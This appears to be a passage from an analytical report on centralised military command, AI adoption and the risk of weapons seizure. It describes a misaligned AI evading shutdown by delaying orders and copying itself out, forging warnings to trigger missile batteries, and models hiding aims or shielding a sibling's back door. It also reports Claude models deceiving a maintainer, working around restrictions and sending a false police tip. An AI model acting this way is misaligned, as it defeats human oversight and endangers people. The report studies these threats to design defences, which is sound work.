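More recent work suggests that the doctrine is still in use. In *Emulating China's Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training* (2025), the US Army's training command, TRADOC, tells trainers to expect attacks on command posts first, then on advanced weapons, support systems and morale. The PLA may find the posts through their electronic emissions. A briefing by the China specialist Wuthnow lists system destruction warfare as a core concept alongside a newer one, "multi-domain integrated joint ops".

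These sources are much better evidence of the PLA's intentions than of its capabilities. Engstrom warns that many of the systems described in the Chinese texts were still aspirations, and the PLA hasn't fought a major war since 1979.

### Adaptation, measurement and escalation

Enemies repair and replace what they lose, and attackers often can't tell how far they have succeeded. In February 1944, American bombers damaged or destroyed about 75 per cent of the buildings in the German fighter factories they attacked. Allied intelligence estimated that Germany made 655 single-engine fighters the next month, but the actual figure was 1,581. Most of the machine tools had survived, and the Germans quickly moved them elsewhere.

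Analysts in 1991 sometimes underestimated the damage from bombing. A bomb could wreck everything inside an aircraft bunker and leave only a small hole in the structure, so some destroyed bunkers looked almost untouched in photographs. Damage to command is even harder to assess, because a headquarters that has gone silent may have moved, switched to a buried cable or been destroyed.

War on the Rocks criticises Warden for hoping to land a decisive blow, arguing that long campaigns against an enemy's supplies and movements have a better record. The 1991 war can't settle this argument because the coalition did both. But it is evidence against relying on a quick collapse. The original plan called for six days of bombing, and Iraq's leadership was still functioning after more than five weeks.

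Killing a leader may not help either. A successor might have the same aims, and the dead leader might become a martyr.

Attacks on command can also make a war harder to end. If only leaders can concede, as Warden argued, an attacker who cuts leaders off from their troops may leave nobody able to order the troops to stop. When the two sides met at Safwan on 3 March 1991 to settle the ceasefire terms, the coalition needed Iraqi generals who could still speak for their army.

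The danger is greatest with nuclear weapons. A government that loses its communications may not know whether the attacker wants to win a conventional battle or is preparing a nuclear strike, particularly if the same satellites serve its conventional and nuclear forces. It might then use its nuclear weapons while it still can. Annahar's *The rise of algorithmic war*, a commentary on a RAND report, notes the absence of Chinese discussion of nuclear escalation linked to AI. That absence is weak evidence about Chinese planning, much of which is secret.

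### More command posts, and more authority below them

The simplest defence against such attacks is to have more command posts. Engstrom describes Chinese plans for main, alternate, forward and rear posts, some mobile or underground. Two Chinese analysts drew a similar lesson from the Iran war, emphasising distributed command and backup decision nodes, according to Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026). Earlier PLA writers proposed "kill webs" that send information by another route when a node fails.

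Extra command posts help a good deal against bombing. If an attacker has an independent 70 per cent chance of destroying each of four posts, the chance of losing all four is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. Extra posts help much less against software sabotage, because all four probably run the same command program and one bad update could disable them together.

An army can also give subordinates their aims in advance and let them decide how to act when they lose contact. This takes years of training, and rulers have to trust officers who might use that freedom to plot against them. Saddam wanted officers to show initiative but ran a system that discouraged it.

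Annahar reports that the PLA may use AI to make up for weaknesses in its commanders. A later paper from RAND describes China's interest in an "algorithm-based approach" to war that uses AI and large amounts of data. In an article covered by The Washington Times (2026), a Chinese military author called future air warfare "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized", using the PLA's term for warfare shaped by AI.

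None of this shows that China lets machines fire without orders. But a government that distrusts its officers has an extra reason to consider allowing it, because grievances over pay and friendships in other regiments can influence officers but not software, although whoever controls the software's updates can still control how it behaves.

### Slowing humans without controlling a weapon

A misaligned AI that wanted to avoid being shut down might only need to keep the people in charge from acting for a few hours while it copied itself to computers they did not control. Paralysing command provides time, one of the four conditions for a seizure, and requires neither defeating an army nor gaining access to any weapon.

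A suspect AI inside a headquarters could apply the PLA's idea of attacking tempo by delaying the order to disconnect it. Suppose the order has to pass through six offices, each of which normally takes ten minutes, for a total of an hour. If the AI sorts the offices' messages and adds 20 minutes at each step, the order takes three hours, and none of the delays looks much like an attack. The AI could also raise false alarms elsewhere to keep senior officers busy.

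The Iraqi experience suggests that such paralysis would be incomplete. People who lose their normal communications find others. An officer can walk down the corridor to deliver a message, for example, and an AI that delays only electronic messages couldn't prevent that. A staff that regularly practises working without its computers would recover sooner. The AI would also need a way to use the hours it gained, because otherwise humans could still shut it down afterwards.

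### When silence counts as an order

A state creates a different danger if it prepares for attacks on command by giving machines standing authority, which is advance permission to act without a new order. For example, a missile battery's software might fire at listed targets if headquarters has been silent for 30 minutes and a sensor reports incoming missiles. The rule is meant to deter attacks on headquarters, since they would not prevent retaliation.

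But communications also fail by accident. Suppose 100 batteries follow this rule and each loses contact for more than half an hour 20 times a year, a total of 2,000 outages a year. If the sensor gives a false alarm during one outage in 500, batteries will fire by mistake four times a year. Reducing this to one mistake every 50 years would require a false alarm in only one outage in 100,000.

A misaligned AI could deliberately create both conditions. If it controlled the communications network, it could cut the link to headquarters, and if the sensor reports travelled over the same network, it could also forge the warning. The batteries would then fire without anyone sending them an order or changing their software. The AI could not choose new targets, but the existing list might be enough to start a war.

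A human crew with the same instructions could telephone a neighbouring unit or notice that nothing had exploded. A state can keep some of that protection by requiring a person at the battery to approve the launch, and by taking the warning from a sensor that doesn't use the shared network. It can also limit what a battery may do when it loses contact. A battery that may shoot down incoming missiles but not attack another country can do far less harm if someone deliberately cuts its link.

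## AI systems in military software development and command

An AI would have to be in use at a headquarters or a software company before it could deliberately delay an order or forge a warning. General-purpose AI models, such as Claude, Gemini and GPT, can write programs, summarise documents and draft plans. The US armed forces already use such models to produce software and prepare orders. Other countries are also adopting AI for military work. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, researchers in Xi'an have used the Chinese model DeepSeek to generate military simulations, and Israel has used two AI systems, Lavender and Gospel, for targeting.

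### AI-written code

The US Navy's weapons centre at Dahlgren, Virginia, runs OpenAI models inside its own network so that engineers can use them without exposing sensitive code. Leroy Mrozowski, who leads software modernisation there, told reporters that developers decide on every suggestion and reject about 70 per cent of AI-generated code before it reaches production (GovCIO's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*). This is one manager's estimate, but it suggests that reviewers at Dahlgren are paying attention. They will probably look less closely as the models improve and fewer suggestions are obviously bad.

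AI-written code also reaches military systems indirectly, through open-source software. War on the Rocks describes a command system whose main application depends on open-source frameworks, which depend on hundreds of packages that small teams of volunteers maintain. Many of these volunteers use AI tools, and by February 2026 Anthropic was offering its coding tool free to up to 10,000 of them. Nobody along this chain records which code a person wrote and which a model wrote.

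The Pentagon's September instruction on software deals with part of the problem. It classes all AI-generated code as "unverified input". Projects must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* calls this record an AI bill of materials. The record won't stop a bad change, but if a model later proves untrustworthy, the Pentagon could use it to find the weapons whose code that model had generated or tested. The record will be least complete for open-source packages, because their volunteers don't work under Pentagon rules.

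### Maven and GenAI.mil

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders find and choose targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that it has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. As with NGC2, an intruder could therefore find in one place what was once spread across several systems.

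Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. That pace doesn't rule out careful checking, since 22 officers working eight-hour shifts each day could spend half an hour on each of the day's 342 targets. There is no public figure for how long officers actually spent.

Stanley's number measures speed and gives little information about accuracy. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven's AI had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm.

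Maven began in 2017 with software that recognised objects in images, and it apparently now uses general-purpose models too. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) repeats earlier media reports that a version of Maven based on Claude helped select targets in Iran. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and a weak source on the US military, so the claim needs confirmation from a better source.

A second programme, GenAI.mil, is meant to give all three million of the Pentagon's civilian and military staff access to commercial models at every classification level. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* mentions plans to put Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, on both classified and unclassified networks.

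### New models within 30 days

GenAI.mil is one of seven projects in the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. Another, Agent Network, will develop AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The Department of War (2026) wants to use these agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

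Under the strategy, the Pentagon must be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and it will treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in law. Offices that refuse a request for data from the Pentagon's AI office have seven days to justify the refusal. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

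Deploying a newer model quickly has possible benefits, since it may make fewer mistakes and an enemy may already have one as good. But 30 days is a short time to learn how a model behaves. It allows a staged rollout only if the stages are brief, and a model that misbehaves only in rare situations could reach every level of the force before anyone sees it misbehave.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

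Hegseth also ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. As Defense One explains, the phrase requires a use of AI to meet only the legal standard the Pentagon applies to force in general. Anthropic, which makes Claude, insisted on two exceptions, one for mass surveillance of Americans and one for fully autonomous weapons (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop working with the company, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk.

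Anthropic sued in two courts. The case in Washington concerns a 2018 law on the security of government purchases (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary injunction in March. She said the government was free not to use Anthropic's products but seemed to be punishing the company for criticising it in public (DW). The appeals court in Washington left the Pentagon's exclusion in place in April, so defence contractors could use Claude only for work outside the Pentagon (MeriTalk). Two of the three judges at a hearing there in May sounded sceptical of Anthropic (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

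In late August a judge ruled for Anthropic. The Pentagon still listed the company as a supply chain risk in September, according to the OECD's machine-written summary *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026). The second case was still undecided, which may explain the listing.

The dispute was about who may limit the use of a model, and it would have arisen even if Claude were perfectly aligned. A supplier that can refuse certain missions has a little of the power over the Pentagon that the United States has over foreign buyers of the F-35. However, excluding a supplier leaves fewer model families, which makes it harder to use one company's model to check another's.

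### Controllability under NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on 5 June 2026, requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt for national security is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means that people can monitor a system's actions and their results, and can step in to correct it. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.

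The definition of controllability sets no time limit. Staff who need an hour to notice and correct a mistake have adequate control over an AI that plans fuel deliveries, but not over one that sends attack drones to targets 15 minutes away. They also need a source of information that the AI can't edit, or the AI could hide the mistake from them.

Steerability is close to what researchers call alignment, but its effects depend on who steers the model. A perfectly steerable model would follow instructions from an intruder or a group of plotters as readily as those from the lawful government.

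The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would remove a single point of compromise, the supplier's ability to cut off service. It would also remove a possible safeguard, because a company that discovered a dangerous aim in its own model would have to persuade the government to switch it off. Approving changes is also hard, because a new version of a model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read, so officials have to rely on tests.

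Agencies had 120 days to submit standard testing methods and to update their buying rules so they could quickly adopt models from several suppliers. They must also end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year.

### Software that directs force

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Officials usually apply this definition to drones and missiles. CSIS proposes extending it to any agent that can do the same, including "the software that commands one and directs the force".

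The change would matter because the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires protections against tampering and cyberattack. Now, a cheap drone that picks its own target may face stricter rules than a program that chooses targets for a thousand drones.

The proposal's scope is less clear. Maven wouldn't meet the definition as long as a person approves every target. CSIS also writes that the proposal would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That is much broader and might include a model that writes drone software. The definition alone would exclude such a model because the model never selects a target, even though it could change how every drone does.

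Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing terms because people already confuse categories such as semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons. This is sensible, but tighter terms for weapons won't help if the policy lacks rules for testing AI, a gap NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out.

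CSIS also wants the military to own one software layer that directs the drones of every service and handles millions of data feeds. Government ownership would protect the layer from a supplier's decisions. But the layer would also be an extremely valuable single point of compromise, so it would need the stricter rules CSIS proposes more than any other system. CSIS suggested building the layer around a planned command for autonomous warfare. The Pentagon has since set near-term deadlines for establishing that command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

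### One model family in three jobs

Several people normally handle a software release, and each may catch what the last one missed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) examines what happens when models from one family write, review and test the code.

Let *b* be the chance that the writer makes a certain kind of flaw in a given task, and *t* the chance that the checker misses it. The share of all tasks that end in an undetected flaw is

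*P* = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*).

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the writer and the checker tend to fail on the same tasks. For example, suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the writer and the checker each fail on 2 per cent of easy tasks and 18 per cent of hard ones. Each fails 10 per cent of the time on average, so if their failures were independent, 1 per cent of tasks would end in an undetected flaw. The actual figure is (0.02² + 0.18²)/2, or 1.64 per cent. Ghanem calls the ratio of the actual figure to the independent one, here 1.64, the coincident-failure ratio.

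Members of a human team can miss the same flaws, but models from the same family are probably more prone to this because they learned what normal code looks like from the same data. Suppose a drone maker's AI assistant puts a dangerous flaw into 100 changes. In this example, an unrelated reviewer misses 10 per cent of the flaws, and an unrelated tester misses 10 per cent of those the reviewer missed. A reviewer or tester from the assistant's own model family misses 80 per cent of the flaws it checks.

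| Who checks the 100 flawed changes | Left after review | Left after testing |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated reviewer and tester | 10 | 1 |
| Same-family reviewer, unrelated tester | 80 | 8 |
| Reviewer and tester both from the same family | 80 | 64 |
| Same family, deliberately protecting the flaws | 100 | 100 |

In the last row, the three approvals amount to one because they all depend on the same model. The drone maker might not notice, because the reviewer and the tester could work for different companies that license that model. Threshold approval would fail in the same way if every key holder asked the model whether the release was safe.

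The 80 per cent figure is invented, and Ghanem stresses that nobody has yet measured all three jobs together. The evidence for pairs suggests the same. In one experiment he cites, five AI coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 versions of the same program, and many versions failed on the same inputs. Taking a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, so variety helped a lot but left about a third of the failures. Another study he cites found that more capable models make more similar errors.

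Buying from different suppliers may help less than it seems to, because suppliers train their models on much of the same public code. Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio for each pair of models, and again whenever either model changes. If the Pentagon adopts new models within 30 days of release, it will have to repeat these measurements continually.

Mathematical proofs and conventional tools, such as programs that detect memory errors, don't share a model's blind spots, but each method covers only certain faults. For example, a proof that a drone never leaves its marked area doesn't show that the marked area is the right one. Ghanem therefore wants people to decide what the software should do, answer for the result and keep the power to stop it. He doesn't ask them to approve every change, because people who approve hundreds of routine changes stop checking.

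Sabotage differs from shared mistakes in that a reviewing model might recognise a back door written by its sibling model and report it, unless it had the same unwanted aim. The coincident-failure ratio would not show whether it had that aim, because a model could find every flaw in a test set and still ignore a real back door.

### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity test with live internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although it often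 said that such an attack would be harmful when asked separately.

On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude models had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction it encountered (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). One model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, and two months passed before anyone detected and reported it. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

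The two incidents show that a current model will sometimes deceive people and cross a boundary to finish a task, and that knowing an action is harmful doesn't reliably prevent it. They don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much their behaviour had improved.

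Neither incident shows that the models could seize weapons. They met only one of the four conditions for a seizure, access, and only weakly, through websites and a project open to contributions from strangers. They had no authority over any vehicle, and none of their actions reached one. They also did not appear to be trying to gain control of anything beyond their assigned task.

The first incident is still relevant to weapons because military software contains open-source code from volunteers much like the maintainer the model pressured. The institute published its investigation about three months after the test, by which time a model on the Pentagon's 30-day schedule would have been in service for two months.

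### From reading to releasing

What an AI could do inside an armed force depends largely on whether it can read data, draft code or orders, or release them. Public evidence is scarcer for each successive level of access.

| Grade of access | Software | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Engineers at Dahlgren use a model with sensitive code | Maven combines intelligence for more than 100,000 users |
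| Drafting | Developers at Dahlgren accept about 30 per cent of AI-generated code | Maven helped officers choose targets in Iran |
| Releasing | No public case of a general model releasing weapon software by itself | No public case of a general model ordering a strike by itself |

An AI with read-only access can learn where weapons are and who commands them, even though it can't move them. It may also gain some influence over what people can read. In October the Pentagon announced a pilot in which AI will help manage the classification of sensitive information (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026). If access controls rely on classification labels, a wrong label could hide a document from the officer who needs it.

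When an AI drafts work for a person to approve, the protection depends on how often that person rejects it. If 2 per cent of 342 proposed targets a day are wrong, officers who reject none for a week will approve about 48 wrong targets. Ghanem suggests adding known errors to the queue, which would be an easy way to test whether reviewers still catch mistakes.

For software releases, the September instruction requires human approval only for AI-generated changes that affect safety or security. Other changes must pass the same kind of review as code written by people, but each organisation decides how strict that review is, based on risk. Someone also has to decide which changes affect safety or security. For example, changing the colours on a map may seem harmless but could make a friendly unit look like an enemy one.

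The revised US targeting doctrine reportedly states that humans initiate actions, but it also describes future systems in which AI initiates them under human control. Lattice already accepts tasks from programs, so letting a general model issue orders instead of just drafting them might require little more than changing its account's permissions.

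## Whether central command makes seizure by a misaligned AI more likely

A change to one account's permissions would matter far more in a force that takes its orders from one program than in a force with a hundred separate command posts. This suggests that central command makes it easier for a misaligned AI to seize weapons. But the same program lets people monitor, repair and recall the fleet, so central command could instead make seizure harder.

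### Four premises and their weak points

The argument that central command raises the risk has four premises, which match the four conditions for a seizure:

1. Reach: one server, program or office can redirect or change many weapons.
2. Access: a misaligned AI may break into it or receive an account there.
3. Authority: the weapons can't tell the AI's orders or software from lawful ones.
4. Time: humans can't stop the weapons before they have done what the AI wants.

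Anyone who argues that central command makes a seizure more likely also has to show that a fragmented force would be harder to seize.

There is good evidence that a single compromise or flaw can affect a whole fleet. Eckersley (2018), in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, warned armed forces that an attacker who can seize one drone may be able to seize every drone running the same code. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives an accidental example in which all the onboard computers failed on eight F-22 fighters as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Scharre notes that people also make mistakes, but thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way.

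Tom Davidson, who studies how people might use AI to stage coups, objected in an interview, AXRP's *46*, that a future army will have hundreds of AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment, not copies of one robot, and that controlling them all from one place might be very hard. This objection is persuasive for a whole army but much less so for a fleet of cheap drones that run the same code. The Pentagon's planned orchestrator software is also meant to overcome this variety, at least for sending orders.

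An AI's access depends partly on choices that humans still control. An army can let an AI draft orders without letting it send them. Davidson adds that armed forces already worry about Chinese spies in AI companies and may check those companies' work closely. However, people can't remove every vulnerability. Scharre cites an error rate of 0.1 to 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code for rigorously tested software. At that rate, a program with 20 million lines, roughly the size he gives for the F-35's, would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, and an intruder might be able to exploit a few of them.

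It is less certain that an AI would seek control of weapons. In the 2026 incidents, models crossed boundaries to finish a task, which is different from seeking power. A 2023 story about a US Air Force drone is not evidence either. Colonel Tucker Hamilton appeared to describe a simulation in which the drone killed its operator for interfering with its mission, but the Air Force called this a "hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation", according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023). Stratton and Kehrt report that Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible.

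The premise about authority is true of a drone that checks only a signature, but designers can make drones check more. Davidson suggests putting two companies' AI systems on each robot, one to control it and the other to shut it down if necessary. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 article from the research organisation where Davidson works, suggests confining weapons to marked areas and requiring several people to authorise their use. If an intruder couldn't remove these measures with the next update, they would stop many false orders, but not one that looked reasonable and stayed inside the marked area.

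Human crews can sometimes recognise an unlawful order. In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented something worse. A weapon that could judge whether an order was lawful might also refuse, but the army would then have to trust the weapon's own AI.

People may have little time to correct a failure because they have to understand it first. Scharre describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the control room had about 2,000 alarms. The operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. Staff whose drones have begun to misbehave could be just as confused.

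Humans would have much longer to respond to an attempt to take over a country, though. One-way attack drones can destroy government buildings but can't guard them, and drones that return need people to charge, load and repair them. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people whose cooperation such rulers need. Until it can, the need for human help makes a lasting takeover much harder. That need gives less protection against an AI that requires only a few hours to copy itself elsewhere, or one that is trying to start a war.

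*AI and Autonomy in War*, an older report from the US research organisation CNA, argues that common fears about AI weapons in general overlook the larger process through which armed forces use weapons, and judges the risk to be low. That process is a safeguard, since a false order may have to get past several people. But CNA measured risk by outcomes such as civilian casualties and attacks on friendly troops, not by the chance of a seizure. Much of the process has since moved onto shared software such as Maven, so one intruder might now be able to affect several of its steps.

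### What central command gives defenders

A headquarters that handles all orders can record them and look for patterns. If an AI sends one strange order to each of a hundred isolated units, each crew may dismiss it as a mistake, but a central monitor could see all hundred. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they "think out loud" in text and leave records that other AI systems can search. The army would have to keep those records where the monitored AI couldn't edit them.

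Central updates also shorten the time an attacker has to use a known flaw. Suppose attackers learn of four serious flaws a year and have a 0.1 per cent chance of exploiting one on each day before the repair. A connected fleet installs each repair within a day, so it is exposed for four days a year and has a 0.4 per cent chance of a break-in. An isolated unit waits 60 days for technicians, so it is exposed for 240 days and has a 21 per cent chance.

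The connected fleet could also be sent a malicious update. If the chance of that is 2 per cent a year, the fleet's total risk is about 2.4 per cent. The two forces would lose the same number of drones on average if isolation made each break-in ten times harder. That is plausible for equipment with no outside connection, but not for equipment that people wrongly believe is isolated. Even if the average losses were equal, the connected fleet would be more likely to lose all its drones at once.

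The army can also protect a few important places better than many minor ones. With 200 security specialists, it could put 100 at each of two central sites or two at each of 100 ground stations. Each central site would then have enough staff for separate build systems, round-the-clock monitoring and regular practice attacks. These defenses work best against outsiders, although the specialists might also notice an AI misusing a valid account.

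Fragmented forces tend to contain neglected equipment. Eckersley points out that computers built into other devices rarely receive automatic security updates and may get little human attention. In 2016 a malicious program called Mirai infected large numbers of them, mainly in video surveillance equipment and home routers. Its operators used them to overwhelm a company that helps direct internet traffic, causing outages of about two hours at services including PayPal and the BBC. One program was able to take over all these devices even though they had separate owners and no common commander.

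Finally, a central commander with a working link can recall weapons. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen, while the Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both began to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, operators could stop launching either, but they might be unable to recall the Harpies already in the air. Jamming can also stop a connected drone from receiving commands, so its owner can't count on recalling it.

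All these advantages depend on humans keeping control of the centre. If a misaligned AI attacks from outside, central command helps people notice the attack and repair the damage. But if the AI already works inside the update or command system, it can use the same links and may lock out the people trying to stop it.

### The Forethought report on coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how people could use AI to seize a country. It considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, planning and hacking. With AI-controlled weapons, a small group could stage a coup in four ways:

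- A leader could have the weapons built to obey that leader, even against the law.
- Someone at an AI company could give them a secret loyalty.
- A group with far better hacking tools than everyone else could break into them.
- Someone could secretly build a new robotic force.

Central command most helps the first and third routes to seizure. If every weapon answers to one office, a leader needs to capture only that office. Hacking is easier when weapons share software, which they might, according to the report, because one company's AI could end up designing most of them in a hurry.

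The plotters may not need most of the army. The report notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. In the AXRP interview, Davidson explains this with a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers generally want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and important buildings, then announce that the army supports them. If nobody contradicts them, each unit assumes the others have accepted the new rulers.

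Davidson thinks that 10 per cent of a robotic force might be enough to seize power if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Stopping when orders conflict is a safe way for a drone to respond to an ordinary malfunction, but it would also help plotters who need the rest of the fleet to stay inactive.

The report recommends buying military AI from several independent suppliers, so that no one supplier's weapons would be enough for a coup. It adds that the suppliers should not all use the same company's AI to design and pilot their weapons, because that AI could put the same secret loyalty into all the weapons.

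If four suppliers each provided 25 per cent of a country's weapons, one disloyal supplier would have more than enough under the 10 per cent figure. Keeping every supplier below 10 per cent would take at least 11 of them, which few armies could manage. Four suppliers therefore protect a country mainly if the other 75 per cent of its weapons can be used to resist, which requires loyal people who can still command them.

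The report also recommends dividing command. Different officers could control small groups of weapons, or orders to a large group could require approval from several officials, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful ones. Each weapon would have a remote off-switch that didn't depend on its neural network behaving properly. This would help stop a rogue fleet, but if one switch controlled every drone, anyone who captured it could disable the loyal 90 per cent. Giving each group its own switch, held by a different officer, would be safer.

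The authors accept that a single national AI project could reduce racing between companies and protect its models better, though it would also create "a single point of failure" for the government and military. In the interview, Davidson thought a very carefully designed central project could be safer than the lightly constrained companies of 2025, but that several well-regulated projects would be safer still. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, a number he called "very made up".

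### From a human usurper to an AI

Much of this applies to an AI acting for itself, because a drone responds to valid orders and software the same way whoever sends them. A fraction of the force might still be enough, shared code would extend an intruder's reach, and independent suppliers would help. The Forethought report also warns that plotters might unknowingly use a misaligned AI that later takes power from them. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, similarly expect most real risks to mix deliberate misuse with other causes, such as misalignment.

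A president can openly order drones to obey the president, and many officials may consider this lawful, but an AI acting alone would have no such authority. Singh's theory also suggests that the AI would struggle to win over the rest of the army, since soldiers would presumably be less willing to accept a machine than a new general. It could try to hide behind a human faction, but it would then need that faction's cooperation.

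A misaligned AI would also have to work out by itself how to hide its aims. Human plotters could use a million AI systems to work out how a model could pass every test, and then train the model to do it. Davidson expects that people will be able to give an AI a secret loyalty before an AI can hide an aim of its own. If he is right, armies will face the threat of seizure by people before seizure by a misaligned AI.

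The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that fear of misalignment might restrain human plotters, because a company chief who could give an AI a secret loyalty should worry that it already had one of its own. Davidson replied that the chief might trust the company's internal tests, but agreed that such worries could make companies hesitate. The same worries would not restrain a misaligned AI that was confident of its own aims.

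Some safeguards work against human plotters or a misaligned AI, but not both. Training an AI to follow the law could make it refuse to help plotters, but a misaligned AI might only pretend to have learned to do so. Perfect obedience would prevent an AI from acting for itself but not from serving a plotter. Requiring several officers to approve large operations helps against both dangers, as long as the officers see the real order on equipment that the AI doesn't control.

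### Four ways to organise 5,000 drones

Suppose four armies each have 5,000 drones, of which 1,000 are in contact with their operators at any moment:

- Central updates with central command: all the drones run one maker's software and take orders from one headquarters program.
- Central updates with local command: the drones run the same software, but only their own crews can give them orders. There are 100 crews with 50 drones each.
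- Diverse software on a shared network: four makers each supply software for 1,250 drones, and one headquarters program commands them all.
- Isolated autonomous units: crews load one maker's software and the mission by hand, and the drones accept no messages after launch.

The table shows how many drones an intruder could affect by capturing the most useful node for each power.

| | Central updates, central command | Central updates, local command | Diverse software, shared network | Isolated autonomous units |
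|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give orders | 1,000 at a time | 50 per station | 1,000 at a time | None after launch |
| Change the software | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,250 per maker | 5,000, if every crew loads the bad file |
| Cut off service | Links and updates for all | Updates for all, links for 50 | Links for all, updates for 1,250 | New software only |
| Alter what commanders see | The whole fleet | 50 per station | The whole fleet | Only what crews report |
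| Worst case | The whole fleet turns while headquarters sees a normal display | A dormant change activates in all 5,000 | False orders reach every drone in contact | A dormant change activates in all 5,000, and nobody can recall those in flight |
| Speed of recovery | Hours if humans still control the centre, weeks if they must rebuild it | Minutes for crews to stop launching, days for a clean release | Minutes to disconnect headquarters, days to check it | Weeks, by hand |

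Eckersley notes that people can generally recover from cascading failures in finance and communications, but perhaps not from one in systems that choose targets and fire. Recovery in that case means regaining control of the drones.

Combining central updates with local command looks safest for an army that has human crews and mainly fears losing most of its fleet. A false order reaches only 50 drones, crews can refuse to launch, and engineers can still patch the software on all 5,000. This protection would weaken if the ground stations installed unchecked software from the same server, as QBase users may have done.

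Diverse software on a shared network probably comes second. It limits a bad release to a quarter of the fleet, but a false order from headquarters can reach drones from all four makers within seconds. The isolated units come a close third, because their isolation blocks corrections in flight as well as false orders. Combining central updates with central command comes last, since an intruder could reach most of the fleet through either the software or the orders.

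### Assumptions that reverse the ranking

The ranking depends first on where the misaligned AI works. If it plans missions at headquarters, local command protects the army well, but diverse software hardly helps. If it writes or builds the drones' software, diverse software is the best of the four options, because the AI can reach only the 1,250 drones from one maker. That advantage disappears if all four makers use the same AI model.

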